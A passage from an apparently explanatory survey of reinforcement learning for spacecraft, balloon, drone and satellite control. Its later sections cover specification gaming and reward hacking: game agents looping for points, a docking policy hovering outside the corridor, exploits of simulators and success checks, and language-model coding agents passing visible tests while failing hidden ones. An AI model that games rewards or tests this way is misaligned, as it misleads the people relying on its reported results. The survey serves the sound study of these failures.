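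For a guess 6 m from the satellite along the x axis, this means x must be at least 5 m, so the craft has to stay on one side of a plane that touches the 5 m sphere. This constraint is stricter than necessary because it also rules out safe positions on the other side of the plane, but the simplified problem has no inferior local optima and a computer can solve it quickly. The policy and controller together took less than 0.12 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.

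In the simulations, the controller followed the learned path until it came too close, then steered around the boundary. The policy still determined where to take photographs, which was the difficult part. One version learned to hold its position while the satellite's tumbling brought each face into view, though this took almost twice as long.

The guarantee holds only if the controller's information is accurate. If the craft is 2 m closer than its navigation estimate, enforcing a minimum distance of 5 m on the estimate allows a true distance of 3 m. A craft that is already moving too fast may also have no permitted thrust that can keep it outside the boundary, so a guard has to intervene before the craft reaches that state.

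### Preparing a policy for real hardware

All the results so far come from simulators, and a policy can fail on a real machine because of a difference as small as a slightly heavier battery. The usual precaution is domain randomisation, in which the simulator picks new values for mass, sensor noise and other properties at the start of every training run. A policy can then score well only if it works across the whole range of values, and the designers hope the real machine's properties fall within that range.

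Fereoli, Schaub and Di Lizia (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Proximity Operations Guidance and Control in Cislunar Space*, warn that networks without memory usually perform well within the training range but often perform poorly outside it, where their guidance can become unstable. They use a network with memory, which can adjust during a flight because the craft's response to earlier commands gives information about its true mass or a weak thruster.

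Engineers can also measure the real machine and correct the simulator. ESA's *Comparing Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning for Guidance and Control in Space* (2023) notes that accurate models are much easier to build for spacecraft than for drones, because space has no air to disturb the flight.

### Loon's balloons

Loon, a sister company of Google, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. A balloon had no engine and could control only its altitude, by pumping air in or out. The wind blows in different directions at different heights, so a balloon could steer by moving to a layer with a suitable wind. To stay near one place, it had to keep changing layers while relying on forecasts that were often wrong and a battery that charged only in daylight.

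Researchers at Google and Loon trained a network to choose whether a balloon should rise, sink or stay level. The reward was highest within 50 km of a chosen point and fell with distance beyond that, and pumping air slightly reduced it. They simulated flights using historical wind data with random variations, so that the network could not rely on any one forecast.

In a 39-day test over the Pacific that began in December 2019, balloons with the learned controller spent 79% of their time within 50 km of the target, compared with 72% for balloons with Loon's earlier hand-designed controller. The comparison is unusually informative because both controllers flew over the same region during the same weeks, and the earlier one was already in commercial use.

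### Racing drones

Swift, a quadcopter from the University of Zurich, raced against three champion pilots in 2022. Its network received an estimate of the drone's position and motion, based on an onboard camera and motion sensors, and output total thrust and rotation rates. Training rewarded the network for progressing towards the next gate and keeping that gate in the camera's view, and penalised it for crashes and jerky commands.

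The researchers first trained the policy in a simulator and flew it on the real track. They recorded how the drone's motion and position estimates differed from the simulation, added these differences to the simulator and trained the policy further in it. Swift won 15 of 25 races against the three pilots and set the fastest time. It lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. The researchers had not trained it to recover from a crash, but human pilots can often keep flying after one.

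In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology won the autonomous drone racing competition in Abu Dhabi. Its drone also beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament, at speeds close to 100 km/h. According to Holt and colleagues, the Delft approach is based on the same kind of network that they train for spacecraft. The Delft network sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second, whereas Swift's network left the control of individual motors to a conventional controller.

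The Delft team trained its network to fly through the gates as fast as possible and varied the properties of the simulated drone to cover the differences between simulation and reality. The drone had only one camera and flew at a venue the team did not control, so this was a harder test of transfer than Swift's. The result shows that the drone can beat champions, but it gives little evidence of how often it would, because a knockout tournament has few races and a single crash can decide it.

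### Control in orbit

After ground tests, the US Naval Research Laboratory tested a learned policy on the International Space Station on 27 May 2025. The policy's objective was to move Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot that flies around the cabin using fans, to a commanded position and orientation. The team trained the policy with PPO, varying the targets and the robot's mass distribution. The team believes this was the first use of reinforcement learning to control a free-flying robot in space.

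*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on the University of Würzburg's 4.2 kg satellite InnoCube, which turns by spinning three small wheels. Spinning a wheel one way rotates the satellite the other way. Once a second, a network converts sensor readings into a command for each wheel. The network's reward is largest when the satellite points within about 1° of its target, and it gets smaller rewards for moving closer.

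The team trained the policy entirely in simulation. They varied the satellite's resistance to rotation by up to 15% on each axis and added 20% more sensor noise than they had measured in a vacuum chamber. The final version also penalised rotating faster than 10° a second and changing commands abruptly. The second penalty was meant to stop the policy from exploiting the first by switching rapidly between extreme commands.

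The satellite relied for safety on a separate program, the Safety Cage, rather than on these penalties. The program limited the wheels and switched the network off if the satellite turned faster than 20° a second. Switching the network off is safe for InnoCube because it collects enough solar power even while it tumbles. A drone or a lander would fall, so it needs a backup controller.

The first flight, on 30 October 2025, used an earlier version of the network that had not been trained under the wheel limits. The network turned the satellite by about 149° and brought all three axes within 1° of the target in 114 seconds. For the remaining four and a half minutes, the largest error was 0.66°.

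Later flights revealed several faults that the simulator did not include. The wheels could take up to 20 seconds to start, and one sometimes failed to respond to commands when it was turning slowly. Djebko and colleagues left the simulator unchanged to see whether the network could still work despite them. On 17 December the final version made seven turns in a row and held every one within 1°. After the first turn, which started from a different position, the turns took longer in orbit than in simulation, at between 44 and 96 seconds each instead of less than 40.

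These errors measure only part of the pointing accuracy. InnoCube has no star tracker, so the team calculated its orientation by adding up rotation measurements from a gyroscope, whose drift would go unnoticed. The team also flew the satellite's standard controller for reference, but nobody had tuned it for high performance. The flights therefore show that the network works in orbit, but not that it beats good conventional control.

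At least two more tests followed in 2026. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) reports one on a satellite in low Earth orbit. In the other, the US Air Force Research Laboratory used a network trained by reinforcement learning to control a satellite's orientation. Infobae's *Cómo funciona la IA que controla satélites sin intervención de humanos* (2026) calls this the first time that AI had directly controlled an essential function of a spacecraft, although InnoCube's network had done so in 2025. The Air Force network learned in simulation and was then tested in a laboratory. In space, it pointed the satellite at its target within a single orbit while avoiding dangerous conditions. Infobae gives no pointing errors to compare with InnoCube's. Mediasat's *Военные США передали управление спутником искусственному интеллекту* (2026) says that many more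 tests are needed before such control becomes standard.

The Air Force satellite carried two safeguards. One detects situations outside the network's tested range and can hand control to a backup system, and the other intervenes if the satellite's state or the network's commands reach a safety limit. During the flight, both ran in shadow mode, recording what they would have done but unable to take control, so their ability to protect the satellite from a bad command has not been tested in orbit.

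## When the score differs from what the designer wanted

Zavoli and Federici's Mars policy finished with an error just under 0.1% because errors below 0.1% did not affect its reward. This did no harm, since they had chosen that tolerance. In other projects, systems have earned high rewards in ways their designers neither expected nor wanted. Often the mistake was in the objective, and the system broke no rules and the software worked correctly.

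Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) review cases of this kind in *Specification gaming*, but the problem predates the term. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues listed "reward hacking", the other common name for it, among five practical problems in AI safety. Krakovna began collecting cases in 2018 in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, and her team had about 60 by 2020. Her list includes only clear hacks, not systems that merely perform badly.

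### Four games

In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, players try to finish the course ahead of the other boats. They also score points by knocking over targets along the way. OpenAI included the game in an internal set of racing games for testing learning algorithms. It used the points as the reward, assuming that an agent that scored well would also finish the race.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. OpenAI, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, reported that its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

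Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had no lagoon. The designers therefore could not have found the problem by reading the reward function alone. They also needed to know that the targets come back and how close together they are.

Players of the dungeon game *NetHack* try to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze of monsters and traps and bring it back to the surface. Success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for succeeding has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore usually reward the game's score, which rises when a player kills monsters, collects gold or descends to a new level. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of going deeper. This case is less clear than *CoastRunners* because an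 agent that cannot survive on the deeper levels may have no better option, so the behaviour could partly reflect a lack of skill.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (2019) consists of small battles in which separate agents, each controlling one unit, are supposed to work together to destroy the enemy. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging an enemy's hit points or shield, but the shields of one race, the Protoss, regrow over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, wait for the shields to recover, and attack them again. If a unit has 100 hit points and a shield of 50, killing it gives 150 points of damage once, while stripping its shield gives another 50 points every time the shield regrows.

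In *Pokémon Red*, a player explores a large world and can go many hours between major achievements. Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play it, wanted to encourage exploration, so his program stored small copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen matched none of them closely. The agent soon found its way out of the starting room, but then it stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, animated flowers and walking characters kept combining into screens that counted as new. Standing there earned more reward than travelling to the next town. Whidden solved the problem by raising the amount by which a screen had to differ from earlier ones to count as new.

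### A bonus that the agent can collect again

All four games have a source of reward that renews itself. Targets reappear, new monsters arrive, shields regrow and animations keep changing. Whether such a source is worth more than the goal depends on how large the reward is, how quickly it renews and how heavily the agent discounts the future.

The probe that flies from A through B and C to a station gets a reward of 10 for docking, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the designer adds a shaping reward, a bonus $b$ each time the probe enters B, to encourage it along the route. The probe can also fly back from B to A.

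If the probe flies straight in from A, it collects the bonus once and docks two steps later, so its return is $b + 0.81 \times 10$, or $b + 8.1$. If it shuttles between A and B for ever, it collects the bonus on every second step:

$$b + 0.9^2 b + 0.9^4 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1 - 0.81} = \frac{b}{0.19}$$

| Bonus | Discount factor | Return from docking | Return from shuttling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
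| 2 | 0.9 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10.8 | 50.3 |

With a bonus of 1, the best policy is to dock, but with a bonus of 2 it is to shuttle for ever without reaching the station. The change comes at a bonus of 1.9, a threshold the designer would have no obvious reason to suspect. A test with a bonus of 1 would show the shaping reward working as planned.

The last row of the table uses the smaller bonus again but raises the discount factor to 0.99. Designers often do this to make an agent more far-sighted. Here it makes the agent worse by the designer's standard, because distant bonuses count for more and never run out. In general, shuttling scores higher whenever $b$ is greater than $10(1 - \gamma^2)$, a threshold that falls towards 0 as the discount factor approaches 1.

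### A docking policy that hovers outside

*SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in simulated spacecraft docking. A shoebox-sized satellite had to come within 1 cm and 10° of the docking position and stay there for 100 steps. At every step, it earned a higher reward the closer it was. It also had to respect safety limits, such as a maximum speed of 5 cm/s within half a metre of the goal. Breaking a limit reduced the reward for that step and all later ones, a method that had already worked well for walking robots.

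The trained policy flew to a point just outside the docking corridor and stayed there. It entered the corridor in only 3.7% of runs and never completed a docking, but it scored 0.971 out of 1 for compliance with the limits.

Just outside the corridor, the reward was nearly as high as at the goal, and the craft ran almost no risk of breaking a limit. Inside, a violation would reduce all the reward it could receive afterwards. Arora and colleagues derive how large the difference can be. If each step inside the corridor reduced the craft's future reward by 30%, a step there would have to give more than 40 times the reward of a step of hovering to be worth taking. A craft that entered slowly enough might lose no reward, but a policy that is still learning approaches clumsily, so its early attempts probably received less reward than hovering did.

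The researchers then added a separate reward for every step in the docked position, and violations did not reduce this reward. The new policy completed 79.4% of its dockings, and its compliance score fell slightly to 0.945. Dropping the limits would also have stopped the hovering. A policy trained without limits docked even more often, but it broke the docking speed limit 12 times as often as the new policy.

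*Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns against ending a training run as soon as the spacecraft breaks the collision limit. If every further step brings penalties, such as those for using the thrusters, the highest-scoring policy may be to crash as quickly as possible to avoid them.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, exam results are less reliable evidence of what students know once students have strong reasons to cheat.

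*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) restates the law in terms of two rewards. The proxy is the reward that the agent optimises, and the true reward measures the intended outcome exactly, though such a measure is usually unavailable outside experiments. The law predicts that optimising the proxy harder will at first raise the true reward but lower it beyond some point.

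They tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, where a computer can find the best policy for any reward. For each environment, they drew a true reward at random, made proxies that differed from it by various amounts, and optimised every proxy with increasing strength. As optimisation strengthened, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Since no designer chose these rewards, the figure does not indicate how often real objectives fail in this way. It does show that random differences between the two rewards can cause the effect without an unusual loophole.

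The falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward. They also tended to be larger with a higher discount factor, as in the probe example, but this second correlation was very weak, at 0.07. Far-sightedness is probably harmful only when the environment contains something like the bonus at B.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall with geometry. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. This makes every policy a point in a space with many dimensions, and every reward function a direction in that space. A simple analogy is someone who wants a walker to get as far east as possible, but measures progress towards the north-east. On open ground, each step north-east also takes the walker further east. When the walker reaches a fence that runs slightly west of north, following it northwards still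 improves the measured progress, but every step now leads west. In the space of policies, the fences are limits such as the rule that an action's probability cannot fall below zero. Once a policy has stopped taking the actions that are bad by both measures, it may be able to raise the proxy only by lowering the true reward.

### When a reward is hackable

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is safe however hard an agent optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examine whether one can exist. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

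$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the average return. In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the proxy and makes the real outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. It sometimes rates a better result the same as a worse one, but it never rates the worse one higher.

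That safety depends on the robot making a fixed choice about each room. Suppose it can also choose at random. One policy cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else. Another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. The proxy scores the first policy 0.6 and the second 0.5, while the owner values them at 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can assign any probabilities to its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same value and so gives the agent nothing to learn from. This holds even among policies that score close to the best possible. If the agent has only a finite number of policies to choose from, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but most modern networks output probabilities and are not limited to a finite set of policies.

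The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition covers every pair of policies, including ones that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues describe it as "arguably too strict". A proxy for washing dishes is technically hackable if some policy washes no dishes but solves climate change, even though an agent finding that policy by accident is not a realistic concern. A hackable proxy may also never lead to hacking.

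In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition that is easier to apply. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it has a lower true reward than the base policy. The *CoastRunners* agent was hacking if the base policy is ordinary human play, because people finish the race and it did not. The *NetHack* campers were not hacking if only winning counts and the base policy is a weak player who would never have won either.

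### More capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether hacking becomes more common as agents get better at optimising. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each proxy, they trained networks of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and measured both the proxy and the true reward.

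The agents got a low true reward with five of the nine proxies. In four of these five cases the drop was sudden. Networks behaved acceptably up to a certain size and quite differently above it. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. It is a problem for testing because nobody can foresee it from good results with small networks.

One of the sudden changes occurred on a motorway, where the network controlled cars joining from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys and used the average speed of all the cars as a proxy. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little, but larger networks stopped them on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 30 m/s when the road is clear and at 28 m/s when another car merges. If the car merges, all 21 cars average 28 m/s. If it stops on the slip road, the average rises to 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6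 m/s, even though that car never completes its journey.

In separate tests, the true reward also fell when agents trained for longer, controlled their cars more precisely or had better information about infections. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so a designer who checked beforehand would have found the proxy reasonable. Only the pairs with very high correlations showed no hacking.

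The kind of flaw seems to matter. One of the four proxies that measured the right things but weighted them wrongly led to a low true reward, compared with four of the five that replaced or left out something important, or measured it in only part of the road network. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but a missing quantity is plausibly worse than a badly weighted one, because the agent can sacrifice it completely without lowering its proxy reward.

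In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments with the game *Riverraid*, making agents more capable did no harm. The proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose together, except for some agents that exploited a software fault.

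Later tests of language models, which can read a description of the task, have given mixed results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible hacking in its test environment only above a certain model size, which is consistent with Pan and colleagues' results. But *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems, showed no significant trend in hacking over time, and among Anthropic's reasoning models the more capable ones hacked less.

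*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave programming agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though it never disappeared. The most severe gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program, and giving the agents more attempts did not reliably reduce them. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it may come from ordinary programming mistakes that the visible tests missed.

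These results conflict less than they seem to. The networks in the traffic simulator learned about their task only through the proxy, so improving a network could only make it better at raising the proxy. A language model also has a written description of what the user wants, and a stronger model is more likely to be able to do the task properly. Hacking should then depend on how hard the task is for the particular model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this, since hacking increased with task difficulty for most of the models and games it covered.

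### Bugs, capability and ingenuity

Some of the evidence suggests that specification gaming is an ordinary bug. Whidden fixed his Pokémon agent by changing one number, and the StarCraft designers corrected the reward they gave for damaging shields. Skalse and colleagues, whose theorem is the most pessimistic result here, acknowledged in 2022 that some care had usually been enough to avoid reward hacking in practice.

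Specification gaming differs from most bugs, however, because it raises the score instead of making the program fail. The *CoastRunners* agent would have passed any test based on points, and OpenAI discovered the problem by watching it play. A repair also removes only the loophole that somebody has noticed. After the StarCraft designers corrected the shield reward, their agents found a flaw in the simulator. Dharna and colleagues write that experienced developers expect most reward functions to contain loopholes and still distrust a new one after extensive testing. It is fair to call these cases bugs as long as somebody can see that the system's behaviour is wrong, which is much easier with a boat going in circles than with a large program or a long spacecraft trajectory.

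Krakovna and colleagues argue that the problem grows as algorithms improve. A very good algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong objective, while a weaker one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. The motorway example fits this. But a better algorithm does not create the loophole, and in *Riverraid* there was little to gain from one. The argument is strongest for a system that learns only from a fixed proxy whose best solution differs from the intended one. It is weaker for language models, because they get better at understanding the request as they get better at exploiting the score.

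Krakovna and colleagues also point out that gaming and ingenuity come from the same process. They compare AlphaGo's Move 37 with a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. Both solutions surprised people and served the stated objective. Krakovna and colleagues place them on one spectrum and say they know of no objective way to separate the good solutions from the bad. The surprising move in Go was welcome because the objective, winning the game, was also what the designers wanted. The flipped block is also a success for a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a number.

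A designer cannot prevent gaming by discouraging unusual behaviour without also losing discoveries like Move 37. Somebody has to compare the result with the intention, and people may disagree about what the intention is. In Pan and colleagues' insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was based on the expected cost of insulin and hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. This happened even though avoiding one $1,350 emergency visit would pay for about 4,200 units of insulin at $0.32 each. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the position of a patient with little money. A doctor whose priority was the patient's safety would consider the same policy a success.

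## When the simulator or the success check can be exploited

In hide-and-seek, hiders should stay out of sight and seekers should find them. Even with an objective this clear, an agent can succeed in a way nobody intended if the simulator allows something that should be impossible, or if the program that checks for success accepts a faked result. Dharna and colleagues separate such cases from wrong scores by the repair they usually need. A wrong score needs a new reward, while a faulty simulator needs a bug fix or a rule that the designers had left unstated. The boundary is fuzzy because designers can sometimes repair the same fault either way.

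Training is good at finding these faults. Suppose random play triggers a bug once in a million games. A tester who plays 300 games has a 0.03% chance of seeing it, but 380 million games of training would trigger it about 380 times at that rate. Training then makes bugs more frequent if they increase the agent's reward and rarer if they reduce it, so the faults the agent still exploits at the end are mostly ones that increase its reward.

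### Surfing on boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated area with movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

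In an early version, the area had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders picked up a wall and kept running, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the area and added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside it.

The teams then developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps after another 75 million games, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the area after 10 million more. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter.

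Box surfing works because the simulator lets agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they are touching the ground. If an agent holds the box it is standing on, the box moves with it. A person doing this on a real crate would need something outside the crate to push against. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building a shelter. They also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

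Baker and colleagues count box surfing among the six stages of strategy they report. It shows that competition keeps producing new behaviour, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted to transfer the skill to a robot.

### Units that leave the battle

In the StarCraft battles where agents had exploited regrowing shields, learned agents control one army and the game's built-in AI, which follows hand-written rules, controls the other. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) defines the goal as winning the largest possible share of battles.

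Jakob Foerster, another of the challenge's designers, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments that used no shaping rewards. The rewards were rising, so the researchers assumed the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the battles, they saw the units running out of the area where the learned agents controlled them. The simulator then handed the units to the built-in AI, which was a fairly good player.

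The objective was sound, and leaving the area did help the army win. Leaving was also much easier to learn than coordinating a fight. The designers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

### Fireballs that never form

A policy trained inside a learned model, like Dreamer's, can exploit the model's errors. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example from a scenario in the shooting game *Doom* where the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

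The model learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict what the player would see next and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted a small controller with 1,088 weights, using only games simulated by the model. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that, in some games, kept the monsters from ever shooting. If a fireball began to form, the player could make it disappear by moving in a certain way.

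This is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller usually reaches situations unlike the data the model was trained on, where its predictions are wrong. The controller also had access to the model's internal state, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the model.

To make exploitation harder, they added randomness to the predictions, controlled by a setting called temperature. The idea resembles domain randomisation for spacecraft and drones. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

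| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scores about 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never shot, whatever the controller did, so this was not really exploitation. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller trained in it did best, though its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556 steps.

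### An Oracle that was not there

A success check can also fail even when the game works as its programmers intended. In one *NetHack* task, an agent receives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added a second reward to encourage exploration. They gave a language model pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and asked which was the better sign of progress. They then trained a network on its answers to reward the agent for promising messages.

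Agents trained only on the task's own reward made no meaningful progress. With both rewards, Klissarov and colleagues report a success rate of about 30%, while Dharna and colleagues report 40%. But the successful agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations, then killed the mould and ate it.

A hallucinating player sees monsters change to look like other characters. The agent approached another monster without attacking it and tried to survive until the monster looked like the Oracle. The success check used only the character displayed next to the agent, so it recorded that the agent had found the Oracle.

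Dharna and colleagues warn that stronger exploration may find exploits in environments that seemed free of them only because they had been tested with weak algorithms. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. The comparison is imperfect, because Klissarov and colleagues had changed the environment to let agents eat more of the items they carried. Still, the agent had to survive a long time to find the trick, and the second reward encouraged survival.

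However, better exploration did not always lead to the trick. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the language model's instructions, keeping nearly the same meaning, the resulting agent learned to go down through the dungeon and find the real Oracle.

They also repaired the check so that it counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents with both rewards still solved this version, though less often. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) includes the original task again and notes that agents can hack it. A success rate on that version does not show that an agent ever reached the Oracle.

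### Items that nobody crafted

Dharna and colleagues describe a related failure in VPT, the *Minecraft* system that learned from recorded human play. Its developers then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for obtaining certain items. The game has a glitch that creates phantom items. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item appears in the inventory without having been made. The player can't use it, but the reward program counted it.

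The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table in this way. Without a real table it could not make a wooden pickaxe, so it never reached the more valuable items.

The glitch mainly benefits an agent that has not yet learned what to do with a table. Suppose every item is worth 1 point and a real table leads to ten more items. By faking the table, an agent that knows how to get those items loses 10 points, while one that does not yet know how loses nothing and saves the wood. This may explain why the problem did not occur when the developers started from a version of VPT trained on the first few minutes of human games, in which players almost always make a table and simple tools.

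In *NetHack*, by contrast, greater skill made the exploit possible. Finding the Oracle completed the task, so no later reward depended on the Oracle being real. A check is harder to exploit if the agent needs a genuine result to earn later rewards.

### Robots that slide along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested whether policies that navigate well in simulation also navigate well on a real robot. They ran the policies in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors used in a 2019 research competition, and on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot.

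They trained nine policies with a version of PPO, each for 500 million steps, varying the sensors and the simulator's settings. The robot had to reach a given point and stop within 20 cm of it, using at most 200 actions. For the tests, they arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 m by 10 m room in three layouts and made a 3D scan of each layout for the simulator. Each policy drove five routes per layout, three times in the room and three times in the scan. Of the 810 runs, the 405 on the real robot took 40.5 hours.

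Kadian and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the policies' simulated and real success rates. A correlation of 1 means that the real rates rise in a perfect straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. With settings close to the competition's, the correlation was only 0.18. Almost all the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

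Part of the problem was that a robot in Habitat slid along any obstacle it drove into, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. The policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding. The simulator also measured each movement as a straight line between its start and end points, even where that line went through a wall, so a policy could appear to take a route shorter than the shortest possible one.

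The researchers searched for better settings by turning sliding on or off and varying the random error in the robot's movements. Simulation matched reality best with no sliding and no random error. The competition's settings had no random error either, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding. The path score in the table gives successful runs more credit for taking shorter routes.

| Comparison of simulation and reality | With sliding | Without sliding |
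|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of path scores | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies ranked in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The figures without sliding are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine policies and room. Nine policies is also a very small sample, so by the usual formula a measured correlation of 0.844 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.97.

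Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their averages do not show this. On the real robot, the three policies trained with sliding had an average path score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it, although the best single policy was one of the six. The two groups also trained with different amounts of random error. The harm is clearer in simulated homes, offices and other cluttered buildings, where turning off sliding lowered the average from 0.61 to 0.34 for policies trained with it and from 0.63 to 0.46 for the others.

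Sliding was also the default in the simulators MINOS and DeepMind Lab at the time, because it makes movement smoother for human players. The 2020 Habitat competition disabled sliding, but the setting remains optional for each project.

More recent work checks simulators in a similar way. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between a standard set of simulated tasks and tests on real robot arms and hands, so systems that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. With simulations built to match the real conditions, the correlation was 0.895. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 for a simulator matched by hand to the lighting, objects and robot of a real test booth. That simulator could also be too hard, as when one policy put a spoon into a bowl in every real trial but in only 80% of the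 simulated ones.

### Finding an exploit

The simplest way to find an exploit is to watch what the agent does, which is how researchers discovered the boat's behaviour in *CoastRunners*, the StarCraft units leaving the battle and the *NetHack* agent staying on the first level. But nobody can watch hundreds of millions of games, so Baker and colleagues also tracked how far the hide-and-seek teams moved objects and how many they locked. Box surfing increased box movement only slightly, which would have been easy to overlook. In its post on the project, OpenAI warns that such statistics can be ambiguous, since they measure how far an object moves but not in which direction.

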